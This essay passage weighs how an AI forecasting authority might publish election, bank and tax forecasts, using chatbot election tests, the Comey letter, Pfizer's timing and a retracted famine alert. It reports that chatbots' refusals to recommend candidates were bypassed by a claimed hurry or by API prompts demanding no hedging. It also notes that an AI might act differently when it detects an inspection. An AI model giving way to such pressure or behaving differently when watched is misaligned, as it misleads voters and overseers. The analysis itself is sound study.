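All of these results describe models from 2024. By the congressional elections of November 2026, the leading companies were letting their chatbots answer more questions about elections, according to a policy comparison by Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) of Princeton University. In 2024 Google generally stopped Gemini from answering such questions and sent users elsewhere. In 2026 it allowed answers but still relied heavily on links to outside sources. OpenAI added voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works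 and live vote counts from the Associated Press. Anthropic showed users a banner linking to voting information and had Claude search the web when users asked about results. Meta, xAI and Microsoft had not published election policies specific to their chatbots.

Prem and Kshirsagar sort election questions into how to vote, live results, information about candidates, and requests for campaign material, with no category for forecasts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promises vote counts after the polls close but does not mention predictions before then. It rules out concealing relevant facts to nudge users in a particular direction, which implies that silence can influence people, but it does not say whether a forecast is a relevant fact.

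### Asking chatbots who would win

Prem and Kshirsagar did not test how the policies worked in practice. Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that studies democracy, tested seven chatbots on voters' questions, including who was winning. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that all seven commonly cited the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi. A chatbot that cites these markets gives the user a forecast without making its own.

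In less formal tests, chatbots also named winners. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, a post on a partisan newsletter, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to consult polls, betting markets and his own model before answering. All ten, including Claude and Gemini, predicted that the Democrats would win both the House of Representatives and the Senate. Without those sources, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. The Democrats won both chambers, according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Pundits Humiliated as Bold Poll Predictions Implode*.

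The chatbots were right when they had polls to read, so their success is stronger evidence that the polls were accurate than that the chatbots can forecast. Ten matching answers also don't amount to ten independent forecasts, because the chatbots were reading many of the same sources.

Grok gave more detail when the journalist Sharyl Attkisson asked it for predictions in late October. *AI: Big Gains for Democrats in Midterms* (Attkisson, 2026) reproduces its answer, in which Grok first called its predictions "pure speculation" and then predicted the closest Senate races to within a percentage point. The Daily Beast's report gives the results of seven of eight such races. Grok was right about five and wrong about Iowa and Kansas, where it had expected Republicans to win.

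Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here's What They Said* describes the largest of these tests, which again used stories. Claude and ChatGPT wrote scenes in which a television presenter announced the winners of 123 races. ChatGPT never declined, while Claude declined about 45% of the scenes when it had only the candidates' names and the date, and about 17% when it also had polls and fundraising figures. Without polls, both models mostly had Republicans winning Texas, Ohio and Kansas, all of which they went on to lose. With polls, all 24 Texas scenes with a clear winner had the Democrat James Talarico winning.

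Talarico did win, but that doesn't make the models good forecasters. After a single win, the more confident forecaster scores better whether or not the confidence was justified. Rational Ground's own statistical model gave him a 65% chance. If that was correct, always predicting his victory would have an expected Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.23 from publishing 65%.

Rational Ground turned the scenes into probabilities by counting how many each party won, so refusals could have distorted its figures. If Claude would naturally have the Democrat win in 50 of 100 scenes, but declined 60% of those and 30% of the others, it would decline 45 scenes in total, the same rate as in the test. The Democrat would win 20 of the remaining 55, so Claude would appear to give the Democrat a 36% chance instead of 50%. The 60% and 30% rates are invented. Rational Ground does not report that Claude's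 refusals favoured either party, but the overall refusal rate alone can't show whether they did.

### Refusals that depend on how and when people ask

Most research on voting advice, as opposed to forecasts, has also found that refusals are easy to get around. When NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, all of them declined at first. After a user claimed to be in a hurry, all but Gemini listed candidates who matched the user's views. Researchers at Innovating for the Public Good call such answers "leaky refusals".

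Whether a model declines can also depend on how people reach it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study in which the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to recommend candidates. Through the APIs, and with an instruction not to hedge, OpenAI's model chose Democrats in 97% of its answers and Grok chose Republicans in 92%. If an AI authority refused to answer the public but answered software developers, a developer could build an app that gave the public its answers.

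Timing may matter too. Before the midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states with close Senate races ask ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. They repeated the experiment with 167 people about a week after the vote. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named the candidate who best matched a voter's priority in 2 of 576 answers before the vote and in 34 of 616 after it. Most of the candidates it named were Democrats.

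This looks like a policy of delaying advice until nobody could use it. However, the researchers had to change the question from "should I vote for" to "should I have voted for", and the new wording alone could have made ChatGPT more willing to answer. The results are preliminary, and 94% of the later answers still named nobody.

### Betting markets fill the gap

People who can't get a forecast from a chatbot can easily get one elsewhere. CNN, CNBC and the Wall Street Journal have signed agreements to use forecasts from betting markets, according to Tufts Now (2026). These markets had some conspicuous failures in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket gave Spencer Pratt, a reality-television star, about a 75% chance of reaching the final round of Los Angeles's mayoral election, and he came third. Kalshi gave the congressman Thomas Massie a similar chance in his party's primary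 in Kentucky, and he lost. Events with a 75% chance should fail to happen a quarter of the time, so two failures don't show that the markets are unreliable, but they do show that a chatbot citing such a price still leaves the result quite uncertain.

A few people may also have a large influence on prices. AC Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that ten accounts placed 17% of all the money bet on congressional races on Polymarket. Heavy betting doesn't prove manipulation, and other traders can profit by correcting a price that somebody has pushed too far. But they need a reason to think the price is wrong, and a political operative quoted in Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) complains that the markets merely react late to polls and news.

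None of these studies measured whether a chatbot's answer or refusal changed how anyone voted. But they suggest that an AI authority's silence would be unlikely to leave voters without a forecast. In the worked case, a voter who asked a chatbot about the government's chances would probably get an answer close to 50%, taken from the polls or a betting market. That would be 20 points higher than the authority's own forecast.

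## Deciding case by case which forecasts to publish

An AI authority does not have to publish everything or nothing. Under selective disclosure, it looks at each forecast once it is ready and then decides whether to publish it. (American securities law uses the same term for a company that tells some investors before others, which is a different practice.)

The best argument for this policy is that publishing forecasts does good in some cases and harm in others. Suppose the authority forecasts a 20% chance that a river will flood a town next week. A flood would kill 100 people without a warning and 40 with one, so publishing the forecast would save 12 lives on average, without making a flood more likely. The authority also forecasts a 10% chance that the weak bank in the worked case will fail, but publishing that forecast would raise the chance to 14%. Deciding case by case, unlike publishing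 every forecast or none, lets the authority warn the town without endangering the bank, at least if depositors don't treat the missing forecast as bad news.

Deciding case by case also lets the authority respond to events that legislators didn't foresee. A publication rule written for floods and bank failures may not cover a new disease or a cracked dam. But the authority sees each forecast before deciding whether to publish it, so its choices can favour one party even if everything it publishes is true.

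### How true findings can mislead

Suppose two parties have ten proposals each, and the authority finds that five of each party's proposals would do harm. It publishes all five of these findings about Party A but only one about Party B. A fact-checker could check all six without finding a mistake, but a voter who counts them will think that Party A has five times as many harmful proposals as Party B.

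How wrong voters are depends on what they assume about the other fourteen proposals. The figures in the table are for voters who initially gave every proposal a 50% chance of being harmful.

| What the voter assumes | Harmful proposals expected from Party A | Harmful proposals expected from Party B |
|---|---|---|
| The unpublished proposals are harmless | 5 | 1 |
| The authority has not examined the unpublished proposals | 7.5 | 5.5 |
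| The authority publishes every harmful finding about Party A and a fifth of those about Party B | 5 | 5 |

A voter gets both totals right only if she knows how often the authority withholds harmful findings about each party, and even then she can't tell which of Party B's other proposals are harmful.

An authority could produce the same imbalance without bias. Suppose it publishes only findings of harm above 1% of GDP, and each party has five harmful proposals. Each of Party A's would cost 1.2%. One of Party B's would also cost 1.2%, and the other four would cost 0.9% each. The published findings add up to 6% for Party A and 1.2% for Party B, while the totals for all ten proposals are 6% and 4.8%. The threshold is reasonable and applies equally to both parties, but it makes a small difference between them look large.

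### Early and late releases before an election

The authority also decides when to publish, and people can learn something from the date. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models an opposition group that obtains damaging material about a candidate at some point before an election. The group knows whether the scandal is real or fake, but voters find out only gradually, once the material is public. The group wants voters to think as badly as possible of the candidate on election day.

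A group with a real scandal to release has no reason to wait, because scrutiny will tend to confirm it. A group with a fake one would like to release it late, to leave little time for scrutiny, but a late release makes voters suspicious. Voters can't dismiss every late scandal, though, because some real ones come to light only at the end of a campaign.

In an example with invented numbers, voters give a scandal released in spring an 80% chance of being real, and journalists will expose half of the fake ones by election day. If a scandal survives until then, voters raise their estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 89%. A fake scandal has only a 50% chance of surviving, so a group that releases one in spring can expect voters' estimate to average 44% by election day. The group would do equally well by waiting until the last week if voters gave late scandals a 44% chance of being real. A group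 with a real scandal gets 89% by releasing it in spring, so it doesn't wait. Late scandals are therefore more likely to be fake, as voters suspect.

Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on 15 scandals involving American presidents who later ran for re-election, from 1977 to 2008. They dated each scandal by its first mention in the Washington Post and used later articles, court decisions and books to classify it as real or fake. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the three months before the election, while the real ones were scattered across the president's term. Over the whole term, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.114). It was much clearer in the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), but that period contained only ten scandals. The researchers who proposed the theory also classified the scandals.

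They found a similar pattern among companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Companies whose shares later did worse than the market had left investors less time between the announcement and the first day of trading. The data fitted the model well when they measured performance over five years, but not over three. They acknowledge that weak companies may have had less time available, rather than choosing a shorter gap to avoid scrutiny.

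The model assumes that the group wants to damage a candidate. An AI authority may not want this, but voters can't be sure of that. It would also have less excuse for publishing late, because an authority that can cost a tax plan in minutes could seldom claim that it had only just finished. If it published the 2% forecast two days before the vote, economists would have no time to check the assumptions behind it. Publishing six weeks before the vote would give them time to find an error, so early publication is some evidence that the authority trusts its own figure.

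### The FBI's letter about Clinton's emails

No public body has faced exactly the same choice as an AI authority, but three cases are similar. The FBI and the drug company Pfizer had to decide what to do about findings rather than forecasts, and a famine-monitoring network published a forecast and then withdrew it.

In July 2016, James Comey announced that the FBI had recommended no charges against Hillary Clinton over her private email server, though he called her and her aides "extremely careless". On October 28th, eleven days before the election, Comey (2016) wrote to the chairmen of several congressional committees that the FBI had learned of more emails that seemed relevant. He added that it "cannot yet assess whether or not this material may be significant", so voters learned about the emails without knowing whether they mattered.

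Comey's critics suspected that he had been holding back the emails. In *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2018), the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed what had happened inside the FBI. An agent noticed the emails on September 26th on a laptop belonging to Anthony Weiner, the husband of one of Clinton's aides. By September 29th, senior officials knew virtually every fact that the FBI would cite a month later to seek a search warrant, but they did almost nothing until the last week of October. The inspector general found their explanations for the delay unpersuasive.

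The delay mattered because the FBI could have finished reviewing the emails before the election. Officials believed in late October that they didn't have enough time, but on November 6th, nine days after his first letter, Comey wrote to Congress again to say that the FBI's conclusion had not changed. At the same pace, a review that started on September 29th would have finished a month before the vote. Comey said that this might have affected his decision to notify Congress.

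The inspector general found no evidence that political preferences had influenced Comey's letter. He was less sure about the delay, because a senior agent who gave priority to the investigation of Russian election interference had sent messages hostile to Donald Trump. If bias contributed to the delay, it was presumably meant to help Clinton, but the letter then reached voters at the worst time for her. Even a correct guess about why someone delayed may not reveal whom the delay will help.

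Comey described his choice as one between "speak" and "conceal". The inspector general called this a false dichotomy, because the choice was between following the department's policy and departing from it. The inspector general concluded that Comey had made "a serious error of judgment". Comey had followed the policy by keeping quiet about the Russia investigation and another into the Clinton Foundation. The inspector general was not persuaded by his explanation of why the emails deserved different treatment.

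One of Comey's reasons does carry weight. He had told Congress that the email investigation was over, and he thought silence would leave a false impression he had helped create. An AI authority would face the same problem if it announced in July that a bank was sound and concluded otherwise in October. Each voluntary publication can create a duty to update it, so an authority that decides case by case gradually loses some of its freedom to stay silent.

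The custom that Comey broke was unwritten. Officials described a long-standing practice of avoiding public steps in an investigation close to an election, typically within 60 or 90 days. Sally Yates, then the deputy attorney general, used no fixed number of days and thought officials should wait whenever a step had a significant chance of affecting an election, unless they had a reason to act immediately. The department considered making the practice a written rule but rejected the idea as unworkable. Its written guidance instead forbids officials to choose the timing of a step "for the purpose of affecting any election". That wording doesn't cover effects that officials foresee but don't intend, so it gave Comey little help with a letter that he knew might affect the vote.

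### Pfizer's dropped analysis

In 2020, Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were testing a Covid vaccine on more than 40,000 people. An independent committee was due to examine the results once 32 participants had caught the disease. The result would be positive if at least 26 of them had received a placebo, according to Buntz (2020). Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, had repeatedly hinted that results would come by October. On October 27th the company revealed that the analysis had not yet happened. Analysts disagreed about what that meant, and one called it a "good thing".

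The presidential election was on November 3rd. On November 9th, Pfizer (2020) announced that the vaccine seemed to be more than 90% effective. The companies had dropped the 32-case analysis after discussions with the FDA, the American drug regulator, and agreed to wait for at least 62 cases. There were 94 cases by the time those discussions ended, and the committee analysed them all on November 8th.

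Science reported that President Trump accused the FDA and the Democrats of denying him a "Vaccine WIN" before the election. Pfizer's CEO, Albert Bourla, replied that he would have released the results earlier if he had had them. According to *Trump Baselessly Alleges COVID-19 Vaccine Announcement Was Delayed* (2020), Bourla said the data arrived on the Thursday or Friday after the election and he learned the result that Sunday afternoon. Reuters' *Pfizer CEO* reports that he also told a New York Times event that the election was "an artificial line" for Pfizer.

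The companies had scientific reasons for waiting. Outside experts had complained that such early analyses would provide too little data about a vaccine that billions of people might receive, according to a news report quoted in Future of Capitalism's *Pfizer Vaccine Timeline* (2020). Ugur Sahin, BioNTech's chief executive, said infections in the trial had risen from one or two a day to ten or more, so the 62nd case would come soon after the 32nd. Compact's opinion article *How Pfizer Fixed the Election* quotes this explanation but rejects it, suggesting that the companies avoided the first analysis because they might have had a legal duty to disclose the result.

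*Pfizer accused of delaying vaccine results to sway 2020 election*, a later article by Demasi in a partisan newsletter, reports that Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer scientist, allegedly said the timing "wasn't a coincidence". It also quotes a researcher who claims that Pfizer's internal documents show the company had every opportunity to publish before the vote. A second-hand remark is weak evidence of a motive, and the claim about the documents would show at most that the companies could have looked at the data earlier. The columnist Max Nisen, in BloombergQuint's *Pfizer Vaccine Announcement Timing* (2020), concluded that the companies had not been withholding data, but he thought their change of plan was open to dispute.

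Dropping the analysis could have postponed good news even if nobody intended it. If the vaccine was 90% effective and equal numbers received the vaccine and the placebo, about 29 of the first 32 cases would have been in the placebo group. The chance of at least 26, enough for a positive result, was 98%. So if the 32nd case occurred early enough, an analysis before the election would almost certainly have been positive.

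The companies say they had no result to withhold. But someone who can guess what an analysis will show can influence the news by deciding not to run it. An AI authority that suspected the government's tax plan was too expensive could put off estimating its cost. A check of the authority's unpublished forecasts would not reveal the delay, because the forecast would not have been made.

### The famine alert for northern Gaza

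The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) forecasts food crises around the world. USAID, the American government's aid agency, set it up in the 1980s and funded it, but intended it to be independent. In November 2024 the network warned, in *Famine (IPC Phase 5) will likely occur in North Gaza*, that famine would become the most likely outcome there unless much more food arrived.

In an alert dated December 23rd, FEWS NET judged it "highly likely" that food consumption and malnutrition had already passed the thresholds for famine, according to Al Jazeera's *Retraction of US Backed Gaza Famine Report Draws Anger Scrutiny* (2024). FEWS NET expected between two and 15 people a day to die from starvation and related illnesses at some point between January and March.

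Jack Lew, the American ambassador to Israel, said the next day that the alert relied on "outdated and inaccurate" data. Jewish Insider (2024) reports that FEWS NET took the alert down within hours. *Aid groups concerned after U.S. says it pushed retraction of famine warning* (Knickmeyer, 2024) reports that USAID confirmed it had asked for the withdrawal.

The factual dispute was about how many people remained in northern Gaza. Lew pointed out that an unknown number of the 65,000 to 75,000 residents had fled in recent weeks. USAID said that it had raised discrepancies in the population figures before publication and before Lew spoke, and that FEWS NET had published without resolving them. FEWS NET had written in the alert that its assessment would hold even if only 10,000 people remained. One threshold for famine is two deaths a day for every 10,000 people, or two a day in a population of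 10,000 and 15 a day in one of 75,000. FEWS NET forecast a range of two to 15 deaths a day, so it seems to have allowed for the uncertainty that Lew described.

The political dispute was about who should decide. Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, accused USAID of letting politics interfere with a body created to avoid it. Scott Paul of Oxfam America, who stressed that he was not judging the data, made a similar charge against Lew. Israel's foreign ministry welcomed Lew's statement and accused FEWS NET of spreading lies. JNS's *US envoy to Israel slams Washington-funded report alleging famine in Gaza* (2024) reports that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group, also praised Lew.

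USAID may have been right about the population figures. But after FEWS NET withdrew the alert, readers still knew what it had forecast, and they also knew that its funder had asked for the retraction. If an AI authority withdrew a forecast under pressure, people would have to decide whether it had found a mistake or obeyed an order.

The case also shows that someone other than the forecaster can select which forecasts stay public. If a government lets an authority publish freely but demands withdrawals only when a forecast embarrasses it, the remaining forecasts will make the government look better than it should, even if the authority's staff are impartial.

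### A published test, such as lives at risk

A published criterion might limit such discretion. If the law required the authority to publish a forecast whenever doing so could save lives, the authority would have to warn the town about the flood. It would also have had to publish the famine alert, whatever an ambassador thought of it, unless it had found a mistake in it. Comey's letter would not have qualified, and an early result from Pfizer's trial probably would not have either. The companies still needed safety data that they did not expect until the third week of November, so good news in October would have been unlikely to bring the vaccine much sooner.

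The criterion would need limits, because almost any policy can affect somebody's health. An official who wanted to publish the tax forecast could argue that a larger deficit would eventually force cuts to hospitals. The FBI's media guide in force in 2016 allowed the release of information about an open investigation "to protect the public interest, welfare, or safety", subject to approval. "Safety" is fairly narrow, but an official could claim that nearly any release serves the public interest. A tighter test might cover only deaths that a warning could prevent within a year.

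Precise numbers still leave room for argument. If twelve people a day are dying of hunger in a population of 50,000, the daily rate is 2.4 per 10,000, which is above the famine threshold. In a population of 70,000, it is 1.7, which is below. Whoever chooses the population estimate can therefore determine whether the threshold is met. The AI authority would also have to estimate both how many people were in danger and how many its warning would save. The second estimate is a causal forecast, the kind current AI systems are worst at, and it would require the authority to judge its own influence.

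A similar criterion for banks, such as the amount of savings at risk, would require the authority to publish the forecasts most likely to start a run. Excluding all bank forecasts would be safer, but the authority would then be following a rule set in advance rather than deciding case by case.

Voters can't check whether the authority applies its criterion fairly, because they can't see the forecasts it withheld, but an inspector with full access could. The inspector general who investigated Comey's decisions reviewed more than 1.2 million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, and could compare the letter with Comey's silence about other investigations. However, the report appeared in June 2018, 19 months after the election.

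An inspector would also have to look at the pattern across decisions. When the DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined the FBI's investigative decisions, it asked whether each was reasonable and free of improper motives, not whether it was the best choice. In the example with twenty proposals, an authority might have a reasonable excuse for each of the four harmful findings it withheld about Party B, so the imbalance would appear only when someone counted the findings for both parties. If the authority had picked six of the ten harmful findings to publish at random, a split as uneven as five to one would have had a 10 in 210 chance, or about 5%. That would justify asking for an explanation, though it wouldn't prove bias.

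An AI system allows one test that nobody could run on Comey. An inspector could give a copy of the system the same forecast with the parties' names swapped and see whether it still decided to publish. The test could fail if the system recognised a party from its policies or behaved differently because it detected the inspection. It would also miss cases where politicians had overruled the system. But the test could take minutes, so an inspector could run it before the election.

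### Judging the three forecasts separately

In the worked case, the authority would probably withhold its 30% forecast for the government. Publishing it might reduce turnout and would save no lives. But an authority that decides case by case might well have published a forecast of 50%, since that would only have repeated the polls. Suppose it publishes any election forecast within five points of the polls and withholds the rest. Voters who understand this will infer from its silence that the polls are off by more than five points. They won't know in which direction, so each camp can assume the error favours its own side.

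The AI authority would have a better reason to withhold its forecast of a 10% chance that the bank will fail, because publishing it could help cause the failure. But if the authority later reassured depositors at a sound bank, its silence about the weak one would become more alarming. An authority that judges each case separately would overlook this harm to the weak bank when deciding what to publish about the sound one.

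The tax forecast is the strongest case for publication. The authority has no good reason to wait, and six weeks would give the government time to challenge the figure. But if it published only large discrepancies, it would correct the government's 1.5-point understatement and ignore the opposition's 0.1-point one, so it should publish both costings together.

Even then, government supporters would see that the authority had published a forecast that hurt their party and said nothing about the election or the bank. The authority could reply that voters need to know what a tax plan would cost but not who will win. But it would be giving that reason after seeing that the government's plan was expensive. If the plan had turned out cheaper than promised, the same reason would have required the authority to publish that forecast too, and voters would have only its word that it would have done so.

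## Publishing forecasts on a fixed schedule

Under a fixed publication schedule, the AI authority publishes forecasts on dates, on subjects and at a level of detail chosen before anyone knew the results. For example, a law might require it to estimate the cost of every party's tax plan four weeks before each election. Government supporters who disliked a figure would have less reason to think that the authority had singled them out, because it would have had to publish the figure that day even if it had been flattering.

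### Why silence between dates tells people nothing

Suppose the authority publishes a flood risk bulletin on the first Monday of every month. On the 20th, a resident of a riverside town notices that nothing has appeared for weeks. This shouldn't change her estimate of the danger, because no bulletin was due whether the river was calm or about to flood. Silence would also reveal nothing if the authority never published forecasts on a subject, but under a schedule it does eventually publish them.

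A fixed schedule works only if the rule sets the date, subject and level of detail of each forecast. If the rule left the date open, the authority could hold back a damaging cost estimate until the last week of a campaign. If it left the subjects open, the authority could cover nineteen banks and omit the twentieth. If it left the level of detail open, the authority might print "2%" for one party's plan and "may cost more than stated" for another's, and readers would suspect the worst about the second plan.

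A vague forecast reveals less when the rule requires the vagueness. Suppose a bank's chance of failure is equally likely to be 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%, and the law lets the authority publish only "below 25%" or "25% or more". Depositors at a bank in the lower band will put its risk at about 9%, the average of the first four figures. They can't infer anything from the authority's failure to say "below 15%", because the law doesn't allow it to say that about any bank.

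An AI authority that revises its forecasts daily may already have a forecast for next year's election when it proposes next year's publication dates, so it could choose dates to suit that forecast. A statistics office that decides in December when to publish next October's employment figures can't do this, because the hiring and firing hasn't happened yet. Parliament should therefore set the AI authority's dates, preferably years ahead or by tying them to an event such as the calling of an election.

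### The American rule for economic statistics

The American government publishes its main economic statistics under Statistical Policy Directive No. 3. According to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*, the directive applies to 36 series, including those for employment and consumer prices. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985) justifies the rule on the grounds that figures become less useful to decision-makers as they age, and that the longer a finished figure waits for publication, the more likely it is to leak.

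An agency's last report of each year must give the date and time of every report due the following year. The agency may change a date only in "special, unforeseen circumstances", and it must explain the change fully as soon as it knows the change is unavoidable. For a monthly series, it must also announce any planned change of method at least three reports in advance. This stops the agency from seeing an awkward result and then switching to a method that gives a better one.

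Other officials have to wait 30 minutes after a release before commenting on it, so that people can tell the figures from the government's opinion of them. The Office of Management and Budget shortened the wait from an hour, although none of the 12 public comments on the proposal was in favour, as its *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) acknowledges.

Agencies keep closely to their timetables. Of more than 3,700 releases over ten years, the Office of Management and Budget knew of only five that were unexpectedly late by 30 minutes or more, and the longest delay was two hours. Even these concerned the office, because people who don't know why a figure is late may suspect improper influence. When the release time is fixed in advance, people can't infer anything from an agency's silence before then, but a late release is very noticeable.

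The directive is an imperfect model for forecasts. It covers figures about the recent past, which publication can't make wrong, and it doesn't address figures that might start a bank run. It also leaves some decisions about timing to agencies' judgement. An agency whose early estimates tend to be far from its final ones must either improve them or delay publication until it has a reliable estimate. An AI authority could abuse this discretion, since it could nearly always claim that a forecast needed more work.

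### The missing reports of 2025

On October 1st 2025 the American government partly shut down because Congress had not agreed on its funding. The shutdown lasted 43 days and stopped most work at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table gives some of the changes to the bureau's release dates. The bureau's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* lists all of these except the new date for September's consumer prices, which the bureau announced separately.

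| Report | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September jobs | October 3rd | Published November 20th |
| September consumer prices | October 15th | Published October 24th |
| October jobs | November 7th | Cancelled; some figures published December 16th |
| October consumer prices | November 13th | Cancelled |
| November jobs | December 5th | Published December 16th |
| November consumer prices | December 10th | Published December 18th |

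The October reports were missing because nobody had surveyed households or collected most of the prices. The bureau could not do so afterwards, so it had no October unemployment rate to withhold. But it had probably finished the September jobs report before the shutdown began. Warren (2025), a Democratic senator, quoted a former commissioner who said the report was "likely written in final draft" by then.

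During the shutdown, the Office of Management and Budget had the Bureau of Labor Statistics recall staff to complete the September price figures. The bureau's *September 2025 CPI Release Rescheduled* (2025) explained that the Social Security Administration needed the figures to meet legal deadlines for paying benefits, a reason that favoured no party. But once staff had returned to finish one report, the shutdown no longer fully explained why another was missing. Warren demanded "a detailed explanation for withholding data that is already prepared", and pointed out that the law requires monthly employment statistics too.

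Others inferred what the report contained. In *The Case of the Disappearing Jobs Report*, CEPR, a left-leaning think tank, called the delay a political decision and said the report was "very likely to show more bad news". It noted that a jobs report with excellent figures came out during the previous long shutdown, in January 2019. But Congress had funded some agencies that time, as CEPR also mentions, which weakens the comparison.

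The suspicion was still reasonable for somebody who distrusted the government. Suppose she thought the report had a 50% chance of being bad, and that officials would have found a way to release a good report half the time but would never have released a bad one. The missing report would raise her estimate of the chance that it was bad to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%.

When the report appeared, its results were mixed. Employers had added 119,000 jobs, more than double economists' forecast (Wiseman, 2025, *Economy adds 119,000 jobs in September*). But unemployment had risen to 4.4%, its highest since October 2021, and the bureau revised its August estimate from a gain of 22,000 jobs to a loss of 4,000. Readers can't tell from these figures why officials had held the report back.

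Axios' *The shutdown-imposed data gap could be permanent* (2025) reports that the White House blamed the gaps on the Democrats, whom its press secretary accused of leaving the Federal Reserve "flying blind". The Federal Reserve did have less information than usual. The November price figures came out after its last meeting of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025). A few months later another shutdown delayed the January jobs report, Fox Business' *Government shutdown will delay release of January jobs report* reports.

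An AI authority would be less exposed to delays if a statute set its timetable and its funding didn't depend on an annual vote. The American arrangement gives one office, the Office of Management and Budget, a lot of discretion. It writes the directive and grants exceptions to it, and in 2025 it also had staff recalled for one report but not the other.

A timetable doesn't protect the people who follow it. In August 2025 President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, after an unfavourable jobs report that he called "RIGGED". He offered no evidence, according to Straight Arrow News' *Trump claims US economic data is ‘rigged’*, and two former commissioners, one appointed by a Democrat and one by a Republican, said that the bureau had never rigged its data. A government that disliked an AI authority's forecast could replace or retrain the system before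 the next forecast was due.

### Opposite rules before elections

Countries differ on whether official forecasts should come out during an election campaign. In Australia, the heads of the treasury and the finance department must publish an economic and fiscal outlook within 10 days of the issue of the writs, the documents that formally start an election, according to The Treasury and the Department of Finance's *Pre-election Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025* (2025). In 2025 the writs were dated March 31st, and the outlook appeared on April 7th.

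Australian law also determines much of the outlook's content. The clauses summarised in the Department of Finance's *2025 PEFO* require budget estimates for the current year and the next three, along with the assumptions behind them. The outlook also takes into account every government decision made before the writs were issued that could materially affect the figures (Australian Treasury, 2025), so officials can't leave out an expensive promise to spare a minister embarrassment.

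In the Netherlands, the CPB, an independent economic bureau within the government, has estimated before elections since 1986 how the parties' programmes would affect the budget and the economy. It uses the same methods for each party and publishes the results together. Parties choose whether to take part, so if one is missing from the results, voters know that it opted out and that the CPB didn't withhold its estimates.

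In Britain, by contrast, pre-election rules prevent officials from announcing policies or initiatives that might influence the vote, according to Civil Service World's *Pre-election guidance issued as restrictions on officials come into force*. The rules also apply to staff of arm's-length public bodies, so they would presumably cover an AI authority. The UK government's *General election guidance 2024* (2024) says the civil service must be impartial and be seen to be so. Like the bans on late polls, the restrictions apply whichever party is ahead. British statisticians still publish routine figures during campaigns if they announced the dates beforehand.

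If the public finances are worse than the government has claimed, a rule like Australia's tells voters before the election, while a rule like Britain's may keep the news from them until they have voted. If the finances are better than expected, the government benefits from the Australian rule because the British one holds back the good news. Both rules are neutral in justification and treatment, but a government with bad figures would prefer the British one.

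### A court refuses a delay

In 2017 the British government tried to use its pre-election rules to postpone publishing a draft plan for reducing air pollution. Its previous plan had broken the law, and in November 2016 the High Court ordered it to publish a new draft by April 24th 2017. The environment department had suggested that date itself, although it fell ten days before local elections. After the prime minister called a general election for June 8th, the department asked to wait until June 30th. The ministers' lawyer likened publication to "dropping a controversial bomb", according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court rejects government bid to delay air quality plan*.

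In *ClientEarth v Secretary of State for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, the judge, Garnham (2017), accepted that publishing the draft might influence both elections, though only modestly. But he held that the pre-election rules were a convention that did not bind courts, and "not a trump card". He gave most weight to public health. The department's own analysis estimated that exposure to nitrogen dioxide had an effect equivalent to 23,500 deaths a year. He gave the department until May 9th, after the local elections but a month before the general election.

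No plan could have removed all the pollution at once, so each day of delay would have caused fewer deaths than the 64 a day implied by the department's figure. But if the plan eventually prevented one death in a hundred, the 52-day delay from May 9th to June 30th would have led to about 33 deaths. The department argued that it could make up the lost time later. Garnham rejected this because the department was already supposed to be working as fast as it could.

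Officials had also worried that the government would be accused of cherry-picking which consultations to hold during the campaign. Garnham rejected this concern because the court had made the choice and nobody could criticise the minister for obeying it. An AI authority that published an awkward costing on a date set by law could likewise reply that it had not chosen the date. But the ruling supports publishing a forecast less strongly than publishing a pollution plan, because the government was already breaking the law and a forecast would seldom have so many lives at stake.

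### Who chooses the dates and the questions

Under a fixed schedule, the authority can no longer look at a forecast and then make the political choice of whether voters should see it. Somebody still decides what the authority will forecast and when. If costings came out every January and July, a prime minister free to choose the election date could hold the vote in June, before the July costings. Tying publication to the election, as Australia does, prevents this, but a government can still act without a forecast. In September 2022 a British government announced large tax cuts without the official budget forecast that would normally have accompanied them.

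The question a forecast answers can matter more than its publication date. Imagine a childcare plan that adds 1% of GDP to the deficit for five years and then pays for itself because more parents work. A four-year forecast of the plan's effect on the deficit will show only the cost, while a twenty-year forecast may show a gain. Both forecasts could be accurate, but a rule requiring four-year forecasts favours parties whose plans pay off quickly, even if the authority applies it to every party.

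The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that somebody can design a disclosure rule to persuade people even if they know the rule and everyone obeys it. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate before knowing the result, and must report it truthfully.

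With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody, because each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty and she requires at least 50%. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions, without lying or withholding results, by choosing an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

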